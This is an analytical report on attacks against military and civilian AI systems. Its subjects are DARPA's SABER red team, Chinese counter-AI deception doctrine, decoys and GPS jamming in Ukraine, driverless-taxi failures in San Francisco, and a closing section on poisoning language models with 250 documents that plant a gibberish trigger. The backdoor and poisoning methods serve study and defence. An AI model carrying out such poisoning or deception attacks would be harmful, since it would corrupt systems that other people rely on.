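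DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), will build a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones in field exercises. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most demonstrations of attacks on AI had taken place in laboratory conditions. The programme's page, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" and notes that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The lack of such demonstrations is consistent with RAND's scepticism, but it could also mean that nobody has tried hard enough.

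The plans address several weaknesses of earlier experiments. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells contractors to consider effects on several sensors at once. The red team's access will range from full knowledge of a system to almost none, and DARPA will measure the computing power the team uses. The red team may also poison training data or break into the system to deliver an attack. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, sensors and data links. SABER will share its findings with the systems' owners but will not develop defences.

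The red team will also try to degrade a human supervisor's decisions. In a separate DARPA exercise at Fort Knox, described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, four ground vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a person had to approve every shot. This approval can stop a vehicle from firing at the wrong thing, but it doesn't help when the vehicle never reports a target, which is the failure that hiding is meant to cause.

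SABER is still in progress. DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and awarded Lockheed Martin up to $4.7 million the same month, according to a contract record, HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. The plan is four months of preparation, then nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, then similar exercises with drones. If the schedule began with the February awards, the drone exercises would start in about March 2027.

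DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA must approve anything they publish, so the best measurements of these attacks may never become public.

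## Decoys and jamming in China's exercises and in Ukraine

An opponent can hide from an AI system or show it things that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues tested only hiding in their experiments at RAND, but they explained that if decoys keep triggering false reports from a detector, the people who check those reports waste their time until they have to ignore the system. Chinese military writers have made decoys part of a general plan for fighting an enemy that relies on AI. In Ukraine, Russian jamming sharply reduced the accuracy of several guided weapons within months, although those weapons did not use machine learning.

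### A plan against data, algorithms and computing power

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), uses the term "intelligentization" for bringing AI into its operations and strategy. RAND (2026) calls this a top priority of Xi Jinping and links it to the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. The PLA expects its enemies to depend on AI too. The Defense One article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes the PLA's ideas for exploiting that dependence. It cites a May 2025 article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, which argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to attack data, algorithms and computing power all at once.

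An attack on data changes what the enemy's system takes in. For example, a coating and a set of emitters could make one vehicle match another's radar and heat profile, and even its engine vibration. An attack on algorithms exploits how a model makes decisions, perhaps with inputs designed to send it on a long, fruitless search. An attack on computing power can be a missile strike on a data centre, which the PLA calls a "hard kill", or a "soft kill" that fills the airwaves with noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it.

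In 2020, Chinese military writers already listed data, algorithms and computing power as advantages their own forces should build. The counter-AI plan targets the same three things in the enemy's forces.

PLA Daily is authoritative, but it typically prints four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday. An article there is good evidence of what Chinese officers discuss but weak evidence of what their units can do. Reports of training are closer to practice. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment had its pilots distinguish real targets from fake ones in drills. In April 2025, PLA Daily also warned that commanders could become dependent on technology, and proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice, much as John Hawley wanted for Patriot crews.

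Chinese companies sell some of the equipment the plan would need. According to Singer and Graham, one firm advertises full-size inflatable copies of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, though the advertisement is not evidence that they fool anyone.

Other Chinese texts are similarly general. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defence University, predict that drones and the defences against them will drive each other's development and that contests between algorithms will matter more, but they report no trial. A People's Daily article of 1 January 2026, summarised in English by Chinascope, goes further and concludes that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from experimental theory to active deployment. It describes decoys that make opponents waste their fire while the real forces exploit gaps in the defences.

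In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, a Taiwanese study of China's military AI, Chai and Hsieh (2024) judge that China cannot overcome the American lead in the short term but could compensate with new tactics. Deception would suit a force in that position, because a decoy costs less than a rival AI system.

China's opponents are considering the same methods. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in Taiwan's navy journal on Chinese wargaming, recommends using poisoned data and tactical deception against the PLA's AI. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls for an American doctrine that includes polluting Chinese language models and damaging the hardware that supports them with radio-frequency weapons.

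### The decoy guns at Zhurihe

During an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force launched a heavy night strike on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy one battery after another. When Blue's units began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped them and told them that more than half of Blue's fire units had already been destroyed.

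The Red commander explained afterwards that he had filled the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified them as real. Blue fired at them, which revealed where its own guns were.

Singer and Graham give no date for this exercise and name no Chinese report of it. They also don't explain what the AI contributed. Human analysts looking at the same decoys might have ordered the same strike, so the story shows that decoys can work in an exercise, but not that AI made them work better. To find out, the PLA would have to repeat the strike with and without the AI and count the shots fired at decoys each time.

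Decoys can nevertheless defeat a detector that did well in testing. Suppose a detector reports 90% of real guns and mistakes 20% of decoys for guns. On a test range with ten guns and one decoy, it reports nine guns and 0.2 decoys on average, so about 2% of its reports are false. If an enemy with ten guns sets out 30 decoys, it reports nine guns and six decoys, and 40% of its reports are false. With 135 decoys, 75% are false. The detector's error rates for guns and decoys are the same as in the test, but the mix of objects has changed. An enemy can create this distribution shift with inflatable guns.

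### GPS-guided weapons under jamming

Excalibur is an American-designed 155 mm artillery shell that Ukraine used against targets such as guns and armoured vehicles. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, an inertial navigation system measures the shell's acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from them. A constant error of *a* in the measured acceleration shifts the calculated position by ½*a*t² after *t* seconds, so an error of 0.006 metres per second squared shifts it by 30 metres after 100 seconds. Satellite signals from the Global Positioning System (GPS) correct this drift.

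Russian forces can interfere with the correction in two ways, according to Kyiv Post. Noise jamming drowns out the satellite signals, leaving the weapon with only its inertial system. Spoofing sends false signals, so the weapon miscalculates its position and steers off course.

Sources disagree on how far and how fast Excalibur's hit rate fell. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post put it at more than 50% in early 2023 and less than 10% several months later. The New York Times, as reported by Kyiv Post, gave 55% in January and 6% in August, based on a study of nearly 3,000 shells. In written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), Patt, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, said the rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks, citing Jack Watling, a specialist in land warfare. But that same month, Defense One (2024) quoted Patt as saying the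 fall took "a few months".

| Account | Fall in hit rate | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | More than 50% to less than 10% | Several months |
| New York Times, in Kyiv Post | 55% to 6% | January to August 2023 |
| Patt, in writing | 70% to 6% | Six weeks |
| Patt, in speech | 70% to 6% | "A few months" |

The New York Times dates are the most useful because they come with a stated period and number of shells. But according to the Ukrainian study, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end, and observers did not see many of them land. This casts doubt on the exact figure of 6%, but not on the decline. Even if observers had watched only 19 shells in August and seen one hit, the 95% upper bound on the true hit rate would be about 23%, less than half of January's 55%.

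The reported costs are less consistent with a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6%. The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, or about sixfold, but at a constant price per shell it should have risen about ninefold. The two sets of figures may use different definitions of a hit or cover different periods.

The assessments blamed jamming, but some misses may have had other causes. Kyiv Post points out that the crew's calculations or the target's coordinates, including its height above sea level, could have been wrong. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that did not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. Jamming is still the most likely main cause, since other GPS-guided weapons had trouble too.

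One of them was the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* discusses leaked American documents suggesting that Russian jamming was affecting it. The Washington Post reports that the bombs surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks they were missing by anything from about 20 metres to about 1.2 kilometres. The US Air Force says that half of all JDAMs should land within 30 metres of the target even without GPS, if the aircraft passes on a good GPS position before release. The largest misses were about 40 times that distance, which losing GPS in flight should not cause, so they probably came from false signals or a poor starting position.

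The manufacturer improved the JDAM's guidance in May. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate was lowest in July, though it stayed above 60% for much of the year. Another American bomb, the GBU-39, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. According to the Ukrainian documents, this is because the bomb is small and therefore hard for Russian systems to detect and intercept. Its size may explain why so few are shot down, but not why jamming has so little effect on their guidance. The Russians had also had little time to adapt, since Ukraine received its first GBU-39s in November 2023 and the last assessment dates from April 2024.

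A senior American defence official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian electronic warfare to defeat some guided weapons. Jamming was therefore a known unknown. The extent of the problem was unknown because nobody had used these weapons against an opponent who could jam GPS as well as Russia. Ukrainian observers discovered it by watching where the shells landed.

Repairing the JDAM took about three months from its introduction. No repair for Excalibur succeeded in the period the assessments cover. Ukrainian gunners stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped sending it. The Ukrainians blamed bureaucracy for slow fixes in general. The American official denied this and said solutions sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

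### Drones that recognise their own targets

Jamming also threatens attack drones, because many rely on a pilot who sees through the drone's camera and steers by radio. If jamming cuts the link during the final approach, the pilot can no longer aim. Developers have responded by putting target recognition software on the drone. Once the pilot or the software picks out a target, the drone can finish the attack without a link. Unlike the other weapons, these drones depend on machine learning to do this.

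| System | How it finds the target | Machine learning? | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur, JDAM | Entered coordinates, inertial navigation and GPS | No | Jamming, spoofing, wrong coordinates |
| Drone steered by radio | A human pilot watches the video | Not required | Jamming, decoys that fool the pilot |
| Drone with onboard recognition | A trained model recognises the target in camera images | Yes | Disguise, decoys, unfamiliar views |

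Onboard recognition can let a drone hit its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot, but it also lets the enemy defeat the drone by disguising the target. Suppose, for illustration, that jamming cuts the link in 70% of attacks and that the drone always hits if the link holds. A drone that relies on its pilot then hits 30% of the time. If onboard recognition succeeds in 60% of the jammed attacks, the total rises to 72%. If the enemy finds a disguise that cuts recognition to 20%, the total falls to 44%. That is still higher than 30%, but the drone's success now depends on how well a trained model recognizes targets whose appearance has changed.

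It is hard to establish how well these models perform in the field. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on AI for the Dutch armed forces, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that one open question is how well target recognition works in the real world as conditions drift away from the training data. They also warn that companies tend to sell prototypes and concepts instead of finished, validated systems. They were writing about drones in general, not about a trial in Ukraine, but their warning is a good reason to ask who measured any advertised hit rate, against which targets, and whether the enemy had already seen the drone.

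According to Patt's testimony, units in Ukraine that could reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% "efficiency", while those that depended on companies and long supply chains struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency or say how many of the drones used AI. Units with their own programmers may also have had better pilots. Still, the size of the gap suggests that it helps to have someone nearby who can change the software.

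Both sides in Ukraine have also used decoys. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, possibly to confuse systems that match a camera image against stored pictures of an aircraft, or possibly to give some protection against small drones. If the tyres are meant to confuse image matching, they are a cruder version of the printed patches that RAND tried on a Jeep. A bomber could survive for other reasons, so to learn whether the tyres confuse recognition software, the Ukrainians would need to run the same software on images of the aircraft with and without them.

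### How long a system stays useful

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. They draw the lesson that an armed force had to quickly recognise when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it, and issue something better.

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose a system works for E weeks until the enemy defeats it, its failure then goes unnoticed for D weeks, and repair takes another F weeks. If this cycle repeats, the share of time for which the system is useful is

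E / (E + D + F).

| Weeks effective (E) | Weeks unnoticed (D) | Weeks to repair (F) | Share of time useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The first three rows use invented values. Noticing the failure two weeks sooner raises the useful share from 60% to 75%, while halving the repair time adds about three percentage points because the repair was already quick. The last row uses Patt's estimate that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures emerge. He also wrote that a radio there lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, although Defense One quoted him saying three weeks. If D is 3 weeks and F is 1 week, three months would give a useful share of 76%, and three weeks would give 43%.

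RAND's estimates suggest that detecting an attack is the delay most likely to cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each step of a repair, from writing the patch to training the soldiers who use the system, takes between hours and weeks. They call the time to detect an attack "highly variable" because it depends on luck, on how often somebody spot-checks the system, and on whether statistical alerts are in place. These estimates are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and delivery can take longer than they suppose, as it did with the corrected Patriot software in 1991.

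An unnoticed failure is usually worse than a known one. During a repair, soldiers know that they need another method, but before that they continue to act on wrong answers. Suppose that each week of unnoticed failure does *c* times as much harm as a week of normal service does good, and that a week of repair does neither. The average benefit is then

(E − cD) / (E + D + F).

With the values 6, 3 and 1 and a *c* of 1, the average benefit is 30% of what a system that always worked would provide. When *c* is 2, the average benefit is zero, and the armed force would do as well without the system. Noticing the failure two weeks sooner raises the benefit to 63% when *c* is 1 and 50% when *c* is 2. At Zhurihe *c* would have been high, because Blue lost more than half of its fire units by trusting false targets.

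Missed shots are much easier to notice than missed detections. A gun crew that usually hits 55% of the time would miss four times in a row by chance only about 4% of the time (0.45⁴), so an observer could report a problem after a handful of shells. When a detector overlooks a hidden launcher, the error leaves no visible sign. Somebody has to find the launcher by other means and then check what the detector reported.

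In the model, a system either works or fails, but the JDAM went on hitting many targets after the Russians began to jam it. A repair also restores the system fully in the model, and the enemy takes just as long to defeat it again. Zhang and colleagues say that it is often trivial to update an AI model against one specific attack, but KataGo's attackers got round such repairs by varying their attacks slightly. Soldiers may also refuse to give a repaired weapon another chance. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said in remarks quoted by The Washington Post that people fighting for their lives will try something three times and then throw it aside.

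### Is this just ordinary deception?

Armies have long used dummy guns and camouflage, and they have jammed radios for as long as they have relied on them. The evidence from Zhurihe and Ukraine fits this history. Decoy guns deceived Blue's sensors as they might have deceived a human observer, and Excalibur failed because it relied on a radio signal that the enemy could disrupt. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal analysis of attacks on military AI, agrees that the basic intent of such attacks is not new and compares them with smokescreens used against laser-guided weapons.

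Kwik argues that trained models fail less predictably than people do. A human observer is more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank in a blizzard than on a sunny day, and commanders can plan for that. A model might cope with heavy snow but fail because of a bumper sticker. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence, even when they turned it round. In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent made passing Tesla cars switch on their windscreen wipers by hiding a pattern in a broadcast on a roadside screen.

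A person would immediately see that the turtle was not a rifle, so showing somebody the picture before firing is a good defence against that kind of trick, but a poor one against a convincing inflatable gun, which fools the person as well. The old kind of deception may therefore be harder to stop in a force where people control firing, provided they have time to look and can see the original image.

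Data poisoning has fewer precedents. Kwik imagines soldiers who rush into the middle of any room with a red carpet because the enemy has secretly added that instruction to their training programme. Their commander cannot discover this if they have never entered such a room. Unlike real soldiers, a model learns such an instruction without questioning it. The fault can also affect every drone that runs on the same base model, so one trigger might disable a whole fleet, while an ordinary decoy has to fool each observer separately.

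The claim that this is ordinary deception largely fits what armed forces have demonstrated so far, but it is a weaker guide to what they might do. Data poisoning and computed patterns could make AI systems fail in new ways, but the Chinese accounts describe only plans for using them, not results from combat. An armed force that has not yet prepared for dummy guns and jamming should do that first.

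The law of war generally permits these methods because, as Kwik explains, countermeasures against enemy technology usually count as lawful ruses. The law forbids human shielding and perfidy. Perfidy means gaining an enemy's trust by falsely claiming legal protection and then betraying that trust, for example by pretending to be a civilian in order to kill. Even when an enemy uses decoys, the attacking side must still distinguish soldiers from civilians and take precautions.

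It is less clear who is responsible when a trick makes a weapon hit civilians. A hacker who takes control of an enemy's weapon and fires it is plainly conducting an attack. Kwik discusses a less direct case, in which a force makes an enemy's autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, to draw fire away from its own soldiers. Each side could accuse the other of being the attacker. He proposes deciding such cases by whether the harm was foreseeable. If the side that used the trick could foresee that it would direct fire at civilians, the trick may itself be an attack, and the main duty to take precautions may pass to that side. By this test, a decoy gun in an empty desert raises little difficulty, but people who hang a banner that makes a block of flats look like a military target could be responsible for the strike.

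## Driverless taxis in San Francisco

As Danzig noted, makers of driverless cars can test them on the roads where they will work, and few people there are trying to defeat them. Two companies, Cruise (owned by General Motors) and Waymo (owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet), have run driverless taxis in San Francisco. Their cars still failed in ways the companies had not planned for. Regulators, city officials and the companies published so much about these failures that outsiders can follow them in unusual detail.

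### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street against the signal stopped in the road because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again, dragging her about 20 feet.

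Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent that explains why the car moved again. The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, but it checked only whether either would cross its own path, not whether they would hit each other. It began to lose track of her as she tumbled. Just before the impact, its lidar detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The collision software relied on this poor tracking and classified the collision as a side impact.

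That conclusion determined how the car responded. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it tried to pull over further. It stopped only after the software detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor scrape, because a car left in traffic blocks the road and may cause another crash. After a problem, a car should reach a stable stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects to the name because the risk may not be minimal. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within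 five seconds, but it was already moving.

Cruise staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked her through such an impact. They had a point about the first collision, since Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But Exponent also found that an attentive driver would not have carried on without checking what the car had hit. The events leading up to the dragging were bizarre, but according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the fault that caused it could occur simply after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. The recall covered software going back to October 2021, so testers had two years to try this with a dummy.

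Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, then wrote an update that would have kept the car still. By 7 November it had installed the update on its supervised test cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers on 24 October, saying the company had not disclosed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. At the meeting, Cruise relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the whole recording. Lawyers hired by Cruise and General Motors found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead officials. Cruise later shut down its taxi service.

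### Cones on the bonnet

A few months earlier, the activist group Safe Street Rebel had discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a Cruise or Waymo car. The car turns on its hazard lights and stays put until somebody removes the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that protesters stopped dozens of cars in two weeks and that a technician had to come and reset them.

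Neither company told KQED why the trick worked, so it is unclear what the cars detected. Their sensors probably registered an object right in front of them, and the software followed the usual rule of stopping when a situation is uncertain. Ziwen Wan, a researcher who studied open-source driving software, said that developers make such software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. Stopping is right when a cone marks a hole in the road, but when the cone is on the bonnet, stopping only blocks the street, and an empty taxi has no driver to remove the cone.

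People could use the cone without knowing anything about the software, as with the Marines' cardboard box. The cone worked because the car was designed to stop when it was uncertain. Each additional kind of uncertainty that makes a car stop gives an opponent another way to stop it, and weapons designers face the same trade-off when they choose a fallback.

SFist (2023), a local news site, suggested that the pranksters might be playing a crucial part in the cars' testing. They did some of a red team's work unpaid, but a red team also reports its findings to the system's owners and checks the repair. Neither company appears to have announced a repair.

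### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. By dusk, some were stopped in intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

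The cars were designed to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a car sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

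Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo told the city that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for all its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*.

Success in small power cuts was a poor guide to a large one because delays build up once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented rates, that each check takes two minutes, so seventy workers can answer 35 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, the workers keep up. If 40 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes almost nine minutes to reach a worker. A one-third increase in requests is enough to cause this delay,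 even with no change to the cars' software.

The same overload made it hard for emergency workers to reach Waymo. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine headed to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) suggests that the mayor did not learn of this until more than two hours later. In a filing to the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

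CBS News instead blames a mobile network failure that cut off the cars' contact with Waymo. Waymo's account has better support. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a company witness said that the cars performed well early on and that remote checks had overloaded the system by evening. But the timing does not exclude network trouble, because mobile masts can run on backup power for a while before they fail.

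Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague had already urged companies and regulators to plan for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. The overload was therefore a known unknown to some outsiders, and Waymo could have measured it by simulating a citywide traffic signal outage and counting the cars' requests for remote assistance.

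Within three days Waymo announced an update that would tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures. The power-cut update could not have prevented dozens of its cars from getting stuck again on 4 July 2026, this time in heavy traffic after a firework display. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

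### Recalls in 2026

Waymo also recalled its software several times in 2026. Such a recall usually means a software update or new limits on where the cars may drive, so the same cars can appear in several recalls.

| Recall | Cars | Fault | Reported events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slows for a flooded road but may not stop | First on 20 April |
| June | 3,871 | Drives into closed freeway construction zones | At least 13 entries |
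| November | 4,488 | Drives into closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions |
| November | 4,488 | May disregard a police officer's stop signal once the officer is hidden | One collision |

Waymo responded to the flooding problem on the day of the first incident by restricting its cars in bad weather, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports. The freeway problem was harder to fix. Waymo had voluntarily restricted freeway driving before the June recall, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, but its cars were back on freeways by the autumn and entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three days later its cars entered closed lanes three more times, as Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an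 toàn lớn* reports. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the problem an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too.

An earlier fix may also have failed. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators opened a new inquiry in November 2026.

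The police officer case resembles older failures in which cars lost information about people they had already detected. The car stopped when the officer signalled, but once passing traffic hid the officer, it drove on and hit another vehicle. Cruise's car had lost track of a person it had just seen get hurt, and Uber's test car had discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabelled her. Developers who knew of those cases had reason to test whether their own cars would lose such information.

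### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers in 2013 caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had no fatal crashes at all, the 3/n rule gives the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no worse:

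3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went into service.

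Fleets have grown since then. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, which at the same hypothetical pace would cover 275 million miles in six months. By the end of 2025, its cars had actually driven over 100 million miles without a driver. At the human rate, 100 million miles would produce about one death, with a one-in-three chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a lower death rate.

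The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo claims 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. An 80% drop would leave about 15, a difference far too large to be luck. However, the figures come from Waymo itself, and the comparison could mislead if its cars drive on easier roads or in better weather than the human drivers it uses as a benchmark. Because of software updates, no single version drove all those miles.

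Cruise had driven fewer miles, so its record put a looser limit on its injury rate. The company said the 2023 crash was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles. Five million miles without such an injury give an upper bound of 60 pedestrian injuries per 100 million miles, which is not far below the human rate for all kinds of injury.

### When the whole fleet stops

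A low crash rate is good evidence that a driverless taxi will carry its passenger safely on an ordinary day, but it gives little information about how the taxi will perform in a blackout. This is partly because a stopped car that blocks a fire engine doesn't count as a crash, so the stoppages in December hardly affect Waymo's safety statistics.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 taxis, and each taxi is stalled for one hour in every 1,000. In the first fleet, the stalls are independent, so about one taxi is stalled at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stalled is about one in nine million. In the second fleet, all 1,000 taxis stall during the same hour, roughly once every six weeks, which can close a city's streets.

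Human drivers share causes of failure too, such as ice, but they do not all react the same way. Waymo's cars share software, maps and a pool of remote workers. An estimated 100% of the cars covered by the May recall had the defect.

Miles driven are a poor measure of how well a fleet is protected against such events. Eight hundred cars in one blackout are closer to one trial than to 800. Even if a fleet got through three citywide blackouts without failing, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next would be 63%, because a fleet with that chance of failing in each blackout would still get through all three about 5% of the time (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

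### Using the cars to find the failures

Supporters of rapid deployment can reply that large-scale use is the best way to find failures nobody has imagined. Suppose a fault appears once in every ten million miles on average. A five-million-mile trial has a 39% chance of revealing it, while a 100-million-mile trial is almost certain to. Shared software is then an advantage, because one update repairs every car. When a human driver narrowly escapes a flood, very few others learn from it, but Waymo sent its first flooding restrictions to the whole fleet within a day.

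This argument is strong when a fault affects one car at a time, does limited harm and is easy to see. Waymo's first reported flooding incident, for example, involved an empty car. But discovery through use came too late for the woman under the Cruise car, and the people who bear such risks have often not agreed to them. San Francisco's firefighters and police were already moving stalled cars before the blackout. The school bus and freeway cases also show that a fault found in use may not stay fixed.

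Driving more miles is a slow way to find fleet-wide failures, because adding cars in San Francisco does not make the city's next blackout come sooner. If the number of remote workers stays the same, a larger fleet also makes the disruption worse. A company would encounter more such events by operating in more cities, but drills are quicker. It could cut off remote help to a hundred cars on a closed site, or simulate a city where every car requests help in the same minute, and measure how long the streets take to clear.

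## Language models exposed to poisoned data and hostile instructions

Anyone who can publish a web page or send an email can try to influence a language model. They may poison its training data before anyone tests it, or use prompt injection to redirect it during a task. Researchers have measured both kinds of attack. In 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that could send email and run commands.

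### How 250 documents can poison a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text in a very large dataset, much of it copied from the public web. During post-training, developers use a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders can most easily poison the pretraining data, because anyone can add to the web and nobody reads all of it.

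Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this data, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Their standard training runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. The largest model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

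The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. These taught a model to write gibberish after a particular phrase, the trigger. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without any post-training. Their measure was perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Perplexity is calculated from the probability that a model gives to each token. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

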